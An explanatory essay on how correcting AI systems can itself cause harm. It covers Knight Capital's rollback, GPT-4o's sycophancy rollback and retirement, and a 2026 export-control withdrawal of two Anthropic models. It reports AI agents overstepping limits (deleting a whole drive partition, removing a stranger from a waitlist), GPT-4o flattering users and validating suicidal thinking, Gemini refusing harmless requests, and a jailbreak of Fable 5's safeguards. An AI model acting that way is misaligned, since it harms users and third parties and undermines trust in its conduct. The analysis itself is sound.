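# When undoing an AI system's mistake causes harm of its own

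## How correcting an AI system can do harm

Correcting an AI system means stopping, reversing or repairing a mistake it has made. For example, developers restore earlier versions, regulators order products off the market, and officials overturn an algorithm's decisions. These corrections can also cause harm, sometimes to people the original mistake didn't affect. The best documented early case involved ordinary automation rather than AI, but it shows how a correction can cause harm more clearly than most AI cases do.

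On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

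The flag therefore started Power Peg on the eighth server. The old function had counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting Power Peg. The server kept sending orders, and 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also contained Power Peg, so incoming orders now triggered it on all eight.

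Removing the new code was a natural thing to try, because the trouble had begun on the day it went live. The SEC found that the removal "worsened the problem" but did not estimate how much of the loss it caused. Two other findings bear on the staff's decision. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The firm also had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting would have lost the firm some business, but staff could have done it without knowing what was wrong. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

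### Kinds of correction

What Knight's staff attempted was a rollback. Other corrections change something else, or change it for different people.

| Correction | What it does | An everyday AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Replaces the current version or state of a system with an earlier one | A company brings back last month's chatbot model after complaints about the new one |
| Withdrawal | Ends access to a model or product, for some users or for all | A design app switches off its AI drawing tool |
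| Recall | Repairs or takes back products already in use, by a formal action | A carmaker replaces the driving software in every car it has sold |
| Reversal | Overturns a decision that an automated system made about a person | A bank employee grants a loan that a scoring program refused |
| Retraction | States publicly that people should no longer rely on an earlier output, paper or dataset | A news site announces that its AI summary named the wrong winner |
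| Unlearning | Changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data | A developer alters a chatbot that has been giving out a private person's address |
| Compensating action | Offsets an earlier action that nobody can erase | A shop refunds a customer whom its AI assistant charged twice |
| Containment | Limits a faulty system for a time, while its owners choose a lasting correction | A firm makes its purchasing assistant ask before every payment |

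### What can be undone

How much a correction can undo depends on what the system did. In *The Transaction Concept*, the database researcher Jim Gray (1981) distinguished actions that a computer can fully undo, such as a change to a database record, from "real" actions that it cannot, such as handing out cash. He wrote that once a transaction is complete, only a further transaction can alter its effects. If an employer underpays someone, for example, it makes a second payment to cover the shortfall, and the first payment stays in the books.

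Some actions can be neither undone nor made up for. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 reported incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools, such as by deleting files or making bookings. In one incident, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a single project's temporary files. The agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Another agent, testing what it could do in a booking system, removed a stranger from a waitlist and then reported that it could not restore the person's place.

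A single incident can have some effects that can be undone exactly, some that can only be offset, and some that the company can't reverse at all. Knight could restore its software file for file. It could not erase 4 million trades, but it could get out of the positions they had left it with. It could do neither for outsiders who had traded at distorted prices that morning. An exact undo restores only the system's own state. A company that rolls back a chatbot recovers the earlier model exactly, but it doesn't reverse the effects of advice that users followed in the meantime.

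### Six ways a correction does harm

A correction can introduce a new fault, restore an old one, overcorrect, take away something people rely on, shift the loss to third parties, or leave in place whatever people built on the error. A single correction may do several of these.

The most familiar harm from a correction is a new fault. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic described three cases from the spring of 2026 involving its programming assistant, Claude Code. The assistant sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. Users found the assistant less intelligent, and the company reversed the change nearly five weeks later. To make idle sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic had the program clear old reasoning once. A bug cleared it at every turn instead, which made the assistant forgetful and,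 Anthropic believes, used up users' allowances faster. Finally, to curb wordiness, the company instructed the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction. It then reset every subscriber's usage limits to compensate for lost work that reversing the changes could not restore.

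Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted "negative flips", questions that an old model answered correctly and its successor gets wrong. Across five updates, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 problems on HumanEval, a programming test, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. These were general upgrades of small models, so the rate may not hold for a targeted repair of a large one. *Trace2Skill* (2026) comes closer to repair because it tracks patches to an agent's reusable instructions. One patch fixed 57 tasks and broke 21, and another fixed 26 and broke 46, although neither was aimed at any of the tasks that broke.

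A change at Knight restored an old fault, and the same can happen with AI systems. *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (Engadget, 2025) reports that a July 2025 update to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought a set of "deprecated instructions" back into use for 16 hours. Whether or not xAI meant the update as a repair, the hazard was the same as with Power Peg, because a change can reactivate old material that everyone believes is out of use. Rollbacks always carry this risk, since the earlier version returns with all its defects.

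Overshooting, or overcorrection, replaces an error with the opposite one. Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024, having tuned it to avoid the known failings of such tools and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. The generator then varied people where it should not have. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported images that misrepresented the race of historical figures. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a Google senior vice president wrote that the tuning had made the model "overcompensate" in some cases and become too cautious in others, refusing harmless requests. Google turned off all images of people while it worked on a better version.

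That pause also took away something people relied on. A user who wanted a picture of somebody walking a dog had no part in the dispute over historical figures but still lost the tool. Figma, a maker of design software, similarly disabled its Make Design feature after it kept reproducing Apple's weather app from generic requests. Wang and colleagues note that Figma did so because no narrower limit was available. People make arrangements in the belief that a system or decision will stand, and this reliance usually grows with time. Removing a fault in the first week may do little harm, while removing it after two years can break arrangements that thousands of people have made around it.

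A correction can also harm third parties. Knight's trades moved prices, and the SEC found that some other market participants got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones. The attempted repair set off more of the orders behind those trades, so it presumably caused some of the third parties' losses. In the waitlist incident, if the agent had been able to restore the stranger's place, whoever had moved up in the meantime would have had to move down again, through no fault of their own.

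The last kind of harm comes from a correction that stops too early. Lovable, a service whose agent builds applications for customers, produced a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. According to Wang and colleagues, more than 170 applications were released with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Repairing the agent does not fix code already running in customers' applications. The original error causes that harm, but the correction can contribute to it if the company announces that the problem is fixed and customers stop looking for the flaw.

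### Why AI makes these harms likelier

Knight's router shows that ordinary software is open to all of these dangers, but engineers can look for the fault in specific code. Power Peg was a piece of code on particular machines, and an engineer who knew about it could have deleted it. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers adjusted together during training, and the same weights contribute to answers on unrelated subjects. Changing them to alter one answer can therefore change others, and there is no list of which ones.

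*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for finding side effects of altering a model without knowing in advance what they might be. The procedure gives the original model and the altered one the same prompts. A separate language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a description of how the two versions differ. Another model then receives that description and a fresh answer, without being told which version wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits each version as described. A description counts only if it helps tell the versions apart better than chance, after a statistical adjustment for the number of descriptions tried. As a check, the researchers first planted 36 known personality traits by instruction, and the procedure recovered the planted trait in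 every run.

The researchers then tested knowledge editing, which rewrites single facts directly in a model's weights. They made ten edits to a version of Meta's Llama 3 model, each meant to change one fact. The edited model often digressed into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR, and it described entertainers as political figures. One edit concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital, so spillover from the edits is the likely explanation. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception. On prompts about personality and values, an average of 41 of 135 descriptions passed the test. A conventional test, which records only whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no" on such statements, had shown almost no change, so a developer relying on it would have concluded that the edits had no side effects.

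Unlearning had milder side effects than editing. The team examined a Llama 2 model that other researchers had altered to forget Harry Potter. On the personality prompts, no description passed. On prompts that asked the model to finish a sentence about real people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 passed: the altered model left more blanks, gave vaguer answers and assigned people the wrong roles. The best description scored 0.644 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both the editing and unlearning results come from small models, and the procedure can find only what its prompts bring out, so it may miss rare failures. The editing result is still hard to dismiss as a measurement artifact, because the drift followed the subject matter of the edits.

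Scale adds to the difficulty because one model may serve millions of people, for purposes its developer doesn't know about, and a change reaches them all at once. If a correction spoils the answers of one user in ten thousand, it harms a thousand people on a service with ten million users, and a test of a few hundred questions will probably miss the problem. The cause is also hard to identify from complaints. Anthropic's three changes affected different groups of users on different dates, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The company began investigating in early March and at first could not tell the reports from normal variation in user feedback. The session bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing, and finding its root cause took more than a week.

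Finally, agents act outside the system that runs them. If a chatbot is faulty, its developer can replace the model, and the next answer will come from the new one. But when an agent has deleted a file, sent a message or given up someone's booking, the repair has to be made on another machine or in another person's affairs, where the developer may have no access. Wang and colleagues observe that the person who delegates a task, the person hurt by the failure and the person who has to repair it are often different people. The stranger on the waitlist, for example, had no dealings with the agent or its user and no way to tell either of them to stop.

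## OpenAI's rollback and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is a language model that OpenAI released in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives 451 days as the time it was the default model in ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made the model flatter people. In August 2025 the company withdrew GPT-4o altogether, but after widespread protest it brought the model back for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. By then several families were suing OpenAI over deaths that they blamed on GPT-4o, so there was evidence of harm from keeping the model as well as from withdrawing it.

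### The April 2025 update and its rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it had made "subtle changes" to the way GPT-4o responded. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives a much franker account. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides complimenting users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

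The flattery came from how OpenAI trained the model. After a chat model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it on example answers and then has it write its own. A set of reward signals scores those answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

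OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time, so the testers' impressions were its only evidence against the favourable results. It released the update on the strength of those results. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered this decision the biggest miss. The live comparison had a further weakness, because it too relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that flatters people will tend to do well both in training that rewards approval and in a test that measures it.

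OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version. That took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Knight Capital's staff had caused such problems by hurrying.

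The rollback caused very little disruption, because nobody had used the faulty version for more than about five days and the restored version was familiar. Like any rollback, though, it could not undo advice already given, and ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The company promised to treat personality faults as grounds for blocking a release, to test for sycophancy and to tell users about even small changes.

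### Withdrawal, return and retirement

Three months later, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and seven other models with GPT-5, with no notice period. From 7 August 2025, the older models disappeared from each user's account as soon as it received GPT-5, and old conversations reopened in the new model. Willison explained in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that one aim was to get rid of a confusing menu of models. Fortune (2025) reported that users complained GPT-5 was colder, more like an "overworked secretary" than a friend.

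Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told them that paying subscribers would get the model back. Four days later it was available to all paying subscribers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work. In another, reproduced in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he conceded that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

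In September OpenAI added a form of containment by letting ChatGPT move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through, regardless of which model the user had picked. Someone who paid for GPT-4o could therefore lose it in the conversations where they most wanted it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it was retiring the model because newer models now had the warmth and creative range that people had missed, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was, because it appears to be a share of all users, when only paying customers could choose the model. On a service of ChatGPT's size, 0.1% may still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

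OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for retiring GPT-4o. But it had admitted in the summer of 2025, in a passage Willison quotes, that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The retirement therefore removed a model with a known fault, whether or not OpenAI intended it as a correction.

### Evidence of harm from removal

The #Keep4o posts show that people relied on GPT-4o in two ways. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts and labelled them using ten codes. About 13% of the posts described dependence on the model for work and similar tasks, about 27% described attachment to it as a companion, and 6% described both. One person who used the model as a creative partner called its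 loss without notice "a huge blow to business".

Lai also argues that the lack of choice turned private grievances into a campaign about users' rights. The evidence for this is thin. It shows that certain kinds of wording occur together in the same posts, and Lai treats the link as an association. The sample is also narrow, since all the posts came from only 381 accounts, and more than half of the posts fitted none of the ten codes.

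Wu's study, from August 2026, covers a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. It includes 61,846 posts in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts, which Wu sorted using a small language model, GPT-4o mini. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style and quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count under two headings. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% included a demand for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and 42% included a demand for access to GPT-4o. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts, where one human coder and five language models agreed fairly well. The figures on demands are therefore less certain.

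Both studies sampled campaigners. Neither included a measurement from before the removal, so neither can show whether anyone's state of mind got worse. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made a before-and-after comparison in *Disrupted Companionship*. They first collected 30 events from between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company ended or altered people's ongoing relationships with a chatbot, and sorted them into six types.

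| Type of disruption | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The companion, model or service disappears | 11 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o |
| Users get less interaction, or the app keeps less of it | 7 | The companion app Chai shows only the last 14 days of chat history |
| Rules narrow what users can say or receive | 5 | ChatGPT moves sensitive conversations to other models |
| The underlying model changes | 4 | OpenAI's update of April 2025 makes GPT-4o sycophantic |
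| One way of reaching the companion closes | 2 | The iPhone app of SpicyChat leaves Apple's store |
| A feature disappears | 1 | Replika removes erotic role-play |

Safety or compliance with outside rules was a reason for 15 of the 30 events, compared with 11 for commercial motives and 5 for ordinary product development. Many of these disruptions were therefore attempts to prevent harm.

For 19 of the events the team found a clear date and busy enough forums on Reddit. They ran classifiers over 7.1 million posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it, to find the daily share that expressed anxiety, suicidal thoughts and so on. In simplified form, their model of that share, on a log-odds scale, is

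y(t) = a + bt + cx(t) + θ + ψt

Here *a* + *bt* is the forum's level and trend before the disruption, and *x*(*t*) is the same measure in three unaffected forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. The last two terms apply only from the day of the disruption (*t* = 0), where θ is the immediate jump and ψ is the change in slope afterwards.

For an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8%, and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. These are relative changes, so if 1 post in 100 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 1.11 in 100. The 95% interval for the change in suicidal expression includes zero, so that estimate is uncertain.

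The differences between events are larger. The team rated each event on whether it carried any of four risks, which were removing something that sustained the relationship, falling on especially vulnerable people, being poorly communicated beforehand, and coming without practical help with the transition. When a company removed something that sustained the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 46%, on top of the change in events that left it intact. When it offered no practical help, the odds of loneliness rose by a further 49% compared with events where it did. Under this scheme, the April 2025 update left the relationship with GPT-4o intact, but the August withdrawal did not.

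Do and colleagues measured language in public forums rather than illness, and they included many of the events only because users had complained. The people who post after an upheaval may also differ from those who posted before it. The suicide classifier relies on words and short phrases, so posts about a companion's "death" may have triggered it. Contrary to the other results, grief-related language was more positive in tone after the most disruptive events. The study supports the claim that such removals briefly raise distress among the most engaged users, but it cannot establish how many people were harmed.

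The best-known precedent is the companion app Replika, whose maker removed erotic role-play in February 2023 under legal and regulatory pressure, without announcing it first. The companions kept their other abilities, so this was a smaller change than the withdrawal of GPT-4o. Even so, Freitas and colleagues, as summarized by Do and colleagues, found that the change could make a companion seem like a different being, and that users mourned and their mental health suffered. Lai describes a second study of the episode, in which users treated the removal as equivalent to the companion's death and felt betrayed by the company.

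Unlike Replika's users, many people who grew attached to ChatGPT had not chosen it for companionship. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 on a Reddit forum of more than 27,000 members who discuss their relationships with AI. Relationships typically grew out of practical use rather than a search for a partner, and one of the six themes in the posts was coping with model updates and loss. A developer therefore can't assume that only users of companion apps will grieve when a model is changed or retired.

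### Evidence of harm from keeping the model

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. They allege that GPT-4o made the 16-year-old psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, Fortune (2025) reported. Another suit followed in December over a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The complaint describes a man who was already mentally unstable when he encountered the model, according to Fortune (2025).

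Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, when the version OpenAI restored on 28 April was in service. If the complaint is right about GPT-4o, the rollback removed the flattery the update had added but brought back a model that was already dangerous for some people. OpenAI's account of the rollback covers only what the update changed, and comparing a new version with the old one cannot reveal a fault they share.

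These are allegations, and the cases are at an early stage. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 of them to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) gives the number as 12. In August 2026 the court was still deciding which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). That same week Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of a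 15-year-old. Some of these complaints may not concern GPT-4o.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the campaigners' claim that newer models had lost their empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, each with ten scripted user messages, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, romantic attachment to the chatbot and a minor's self-harm. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each went through every conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies in total. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

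| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Safety of advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy are small enough to be chance (p = 0.115), but those in crisis detection and safety of advice are not. GPT-5-mini noticed danger more reliably but more often gave advice better left to a professional. In the conversations about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for safety of advice, compared with GPT-4o's 9.68. The averages also hide low scores at particular points in a conversation. In the conversation about a minor's self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

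On this evidence, GPT-4o had a real weakness in the situations that matter most, and its replacement had a new, smaller one. The test is weaker evidence on whether the campaigners were mistaken. The researchers reached the models through OpenAI's developer interface, with a short generic instruction and no shared history, whereas the people who protested had talked to ChatGPT for months. The researchers also tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, rather than GPT-5 itself. Nearly all the empathy scores were close to nine out of ten, so a difference would have been hard to detect. What people called empathy may have been a manner of speaking or a familiar personality, and the scoring did not measure either directly.

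### Whether attachment is itself the fault

Some people at OpenAI drew a harsher conclusion from the protest. In August 2025 an employee who posts as roon described receiving many messages that asked for GPT-4o's return and were "clearly written by 4o", according to screenshots collected by Kellogg (2025). In November, according to Wu, the same person called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon. There is a serious argument behind such remarks. If training on approval produces a model that people cannot bear to lose, then their wish to keep it is a symptom of the fault and poor evidence that the model does them good. A company that gives way to the protest leaves the fault in place because of the attachment it caused. Any distress at removal is then part of correcting the fault, and it may be brief, since the extra stress in the Reddit data faded in the two weeks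 after a disruption.

The weakest premise is that attachment to a chatbot is harmful in itself. Members of the forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied often reported less loneliness and better mental health, and few reported harm. The study looked at the most popular posts in a supportive community, and people badly harmed by a relationship with a chatbot may not post there. But the wider research is also divided, according to Do and colleagues. Some experiments show that companion chatbots reduce loneliness, while a longer one links heavy use to more loneliness and less contact with other people. The effects seem to depend on the person and the amount of use, but a withdrawal applies to every user, including those with no attachment to cure, such as the people in Lai's sample who had built their work around the model.

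If attachment to GPT-4o was a harm that OpenAI had caused, that would be a reason to retire the model, but not to do so overnight, since the people it had damaged most would also suffer most from its removal. Doctors usually take a patient off a sedative by lowering the dose in steps, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous, and they are more careful when the dependence is strong. If OpenAI's training produced the dependence, the company also owes the dependent users more care than it would owe people who had merely grown fond of a product.

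This reply has a limit, because a slow retirement keeps the model in front of people in crisis, and some of them may come to harm in the extra weeks. The allegations in the lawsuits concern deaths, while the studies of removal mostly measure distress, so a developer that believed the allegations could not justify a long delay by pointing to the distress. It could treat the two groups differently, as OpenAI tried to do by switching to other models in sensitive conversations and leaving GPT-4o in place for the rest. Users resented the switching. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, 21% opposed this or other interventions in how the model behaved. Switching still seems better than immediate removal or unrestricted access while the developer prepares an orderly retirement.

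### Ways to reduce the harm

The easiest measure is advance notice. OpenAI gave users none in August 2025 and 15 days in early 2026. By May 2026 it was giving 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, according to its release notes. An experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, supports the practice. Users who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than those who had no warning, especially if they were strongly attached. The Reddit data are less clear. Poor communication made no detectable difference on the day of a disruption, but depressive language grew faster afterwards. Notice doesn't prevent protest, since #Keep4o posts peaked around the retirement that OpenAI had announced. Only a company that sets its own date can give notice, which rules it out for many withdrawals that a government orders.

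Phasing out a model gives people time to use the old and new ones side by side. Users had six months to do this between GPT-4o's return and its retirement, even if OpenAI had not planned it that way, and most did move on. Those who remained were presumably the most attached, so a low share of remaining users does not mean that retiring the model will do little harm. OpenAI gave the longest transition to businesses and universities, the customers least likely to need it for emotional reasons. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they could keep GPT-4o in their own customized versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, seven weeks longer than individuals.

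Companies can offer practical help alongside either measure. When Inflection turned its chatbot Pi towards business customers, it gave users a way to export their conversations. The maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, released a version of the software that could preserve the robot's basic functions after the company's service closed. Only 8 of the 30 disruptions came with any such help, so the size of its apparent effect on loneliness is uncertain. Such help costs little compared with running an old model, and an export exposes nobody to the old model's faults.

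Keeping a model available does the most for people who would otherwise lose something, but it also preserves the fault. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it announced no changes for developers, who could still build the model into their own products. Wu reports that four days later OpenAI removed the version that had followed ChatGPT's updates, and that the newest fixed version left was from November 2024. Users attached to GPT-4o could therefore still find it through an outside service, but not quite the version they knew. These services probably lacked ChatGPT's safeguard of switching to other models in a crisis, so this form of access may have removed that protection from the people who most needed it.

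A company can also keep a retired model's weights without offering the model to anyone. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses about future models, without promising to act on them. Preserving the weights lets a company bring a model back if the replacement proves worse, and researchers or courts could in principle examine the model later. But preservation alone doesn't help someone who has just lost a companion or a way of working. Under 4% of the campaigners' posts that made a demand called for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently of OpenAI.

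## The 18-day withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. That afternoon the US Commerce Department had ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Users had no time to prepare for the withdrawal, and the company and the government disagreed about whether there was anything to correct.

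### The launch and the shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organizations because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Through this programme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic aimed to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organizations. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block dangerous requests.

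Officials were already uneasy. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) summarizes Washington Post reporting that the government had approved 111 further organizations for Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One of those additions was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

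Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

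Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull its latest model. A source at the company described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time in which Anthropic was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". Anthropic did not do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that took effect immediately, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. Even by the government's account, Anthropic had less than a day's warning, and its customers had no warning at all.

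### Why an order about foreigners removed the models from everyone

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. This letter was far broader. Anthropic needed a licence to provide the models to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

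In US export law, a foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Giving such a person controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to their home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in California, a customer in Paris, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

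Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A user's location or billing address does not establish citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests also reach a model without anyone logging in to Claude, because they come from a customer's own software or from an agent. Only the customer could know who was behind those requests. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to collect proof of nationality from individuals and businesses, but the order took effect immediately and left no time for that.

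On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organizations and their foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic then had to recognize only the organization, which it could do. The same exemption on 12 June would have spared many of the security teams, but it would not have helped the public users of Fable 5.

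The order's legal basis was weak. Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But the Commerce Department had said in three earlier advisory opinions that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

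Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's most likely reply, that access may gradually give away the technology because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exclude the compiled form of a program, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's replies an export when the possibility of reconstruction does not make a compiled program one.

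### From the letter to the return of access

By Sunday 14 June senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington, and on Monday they met officials at the Commerce Department. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter the same day, which made the order public but not the evidence for it. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions about his evidence, the warning he had given and his criteria for lifting the controls. They asked for answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

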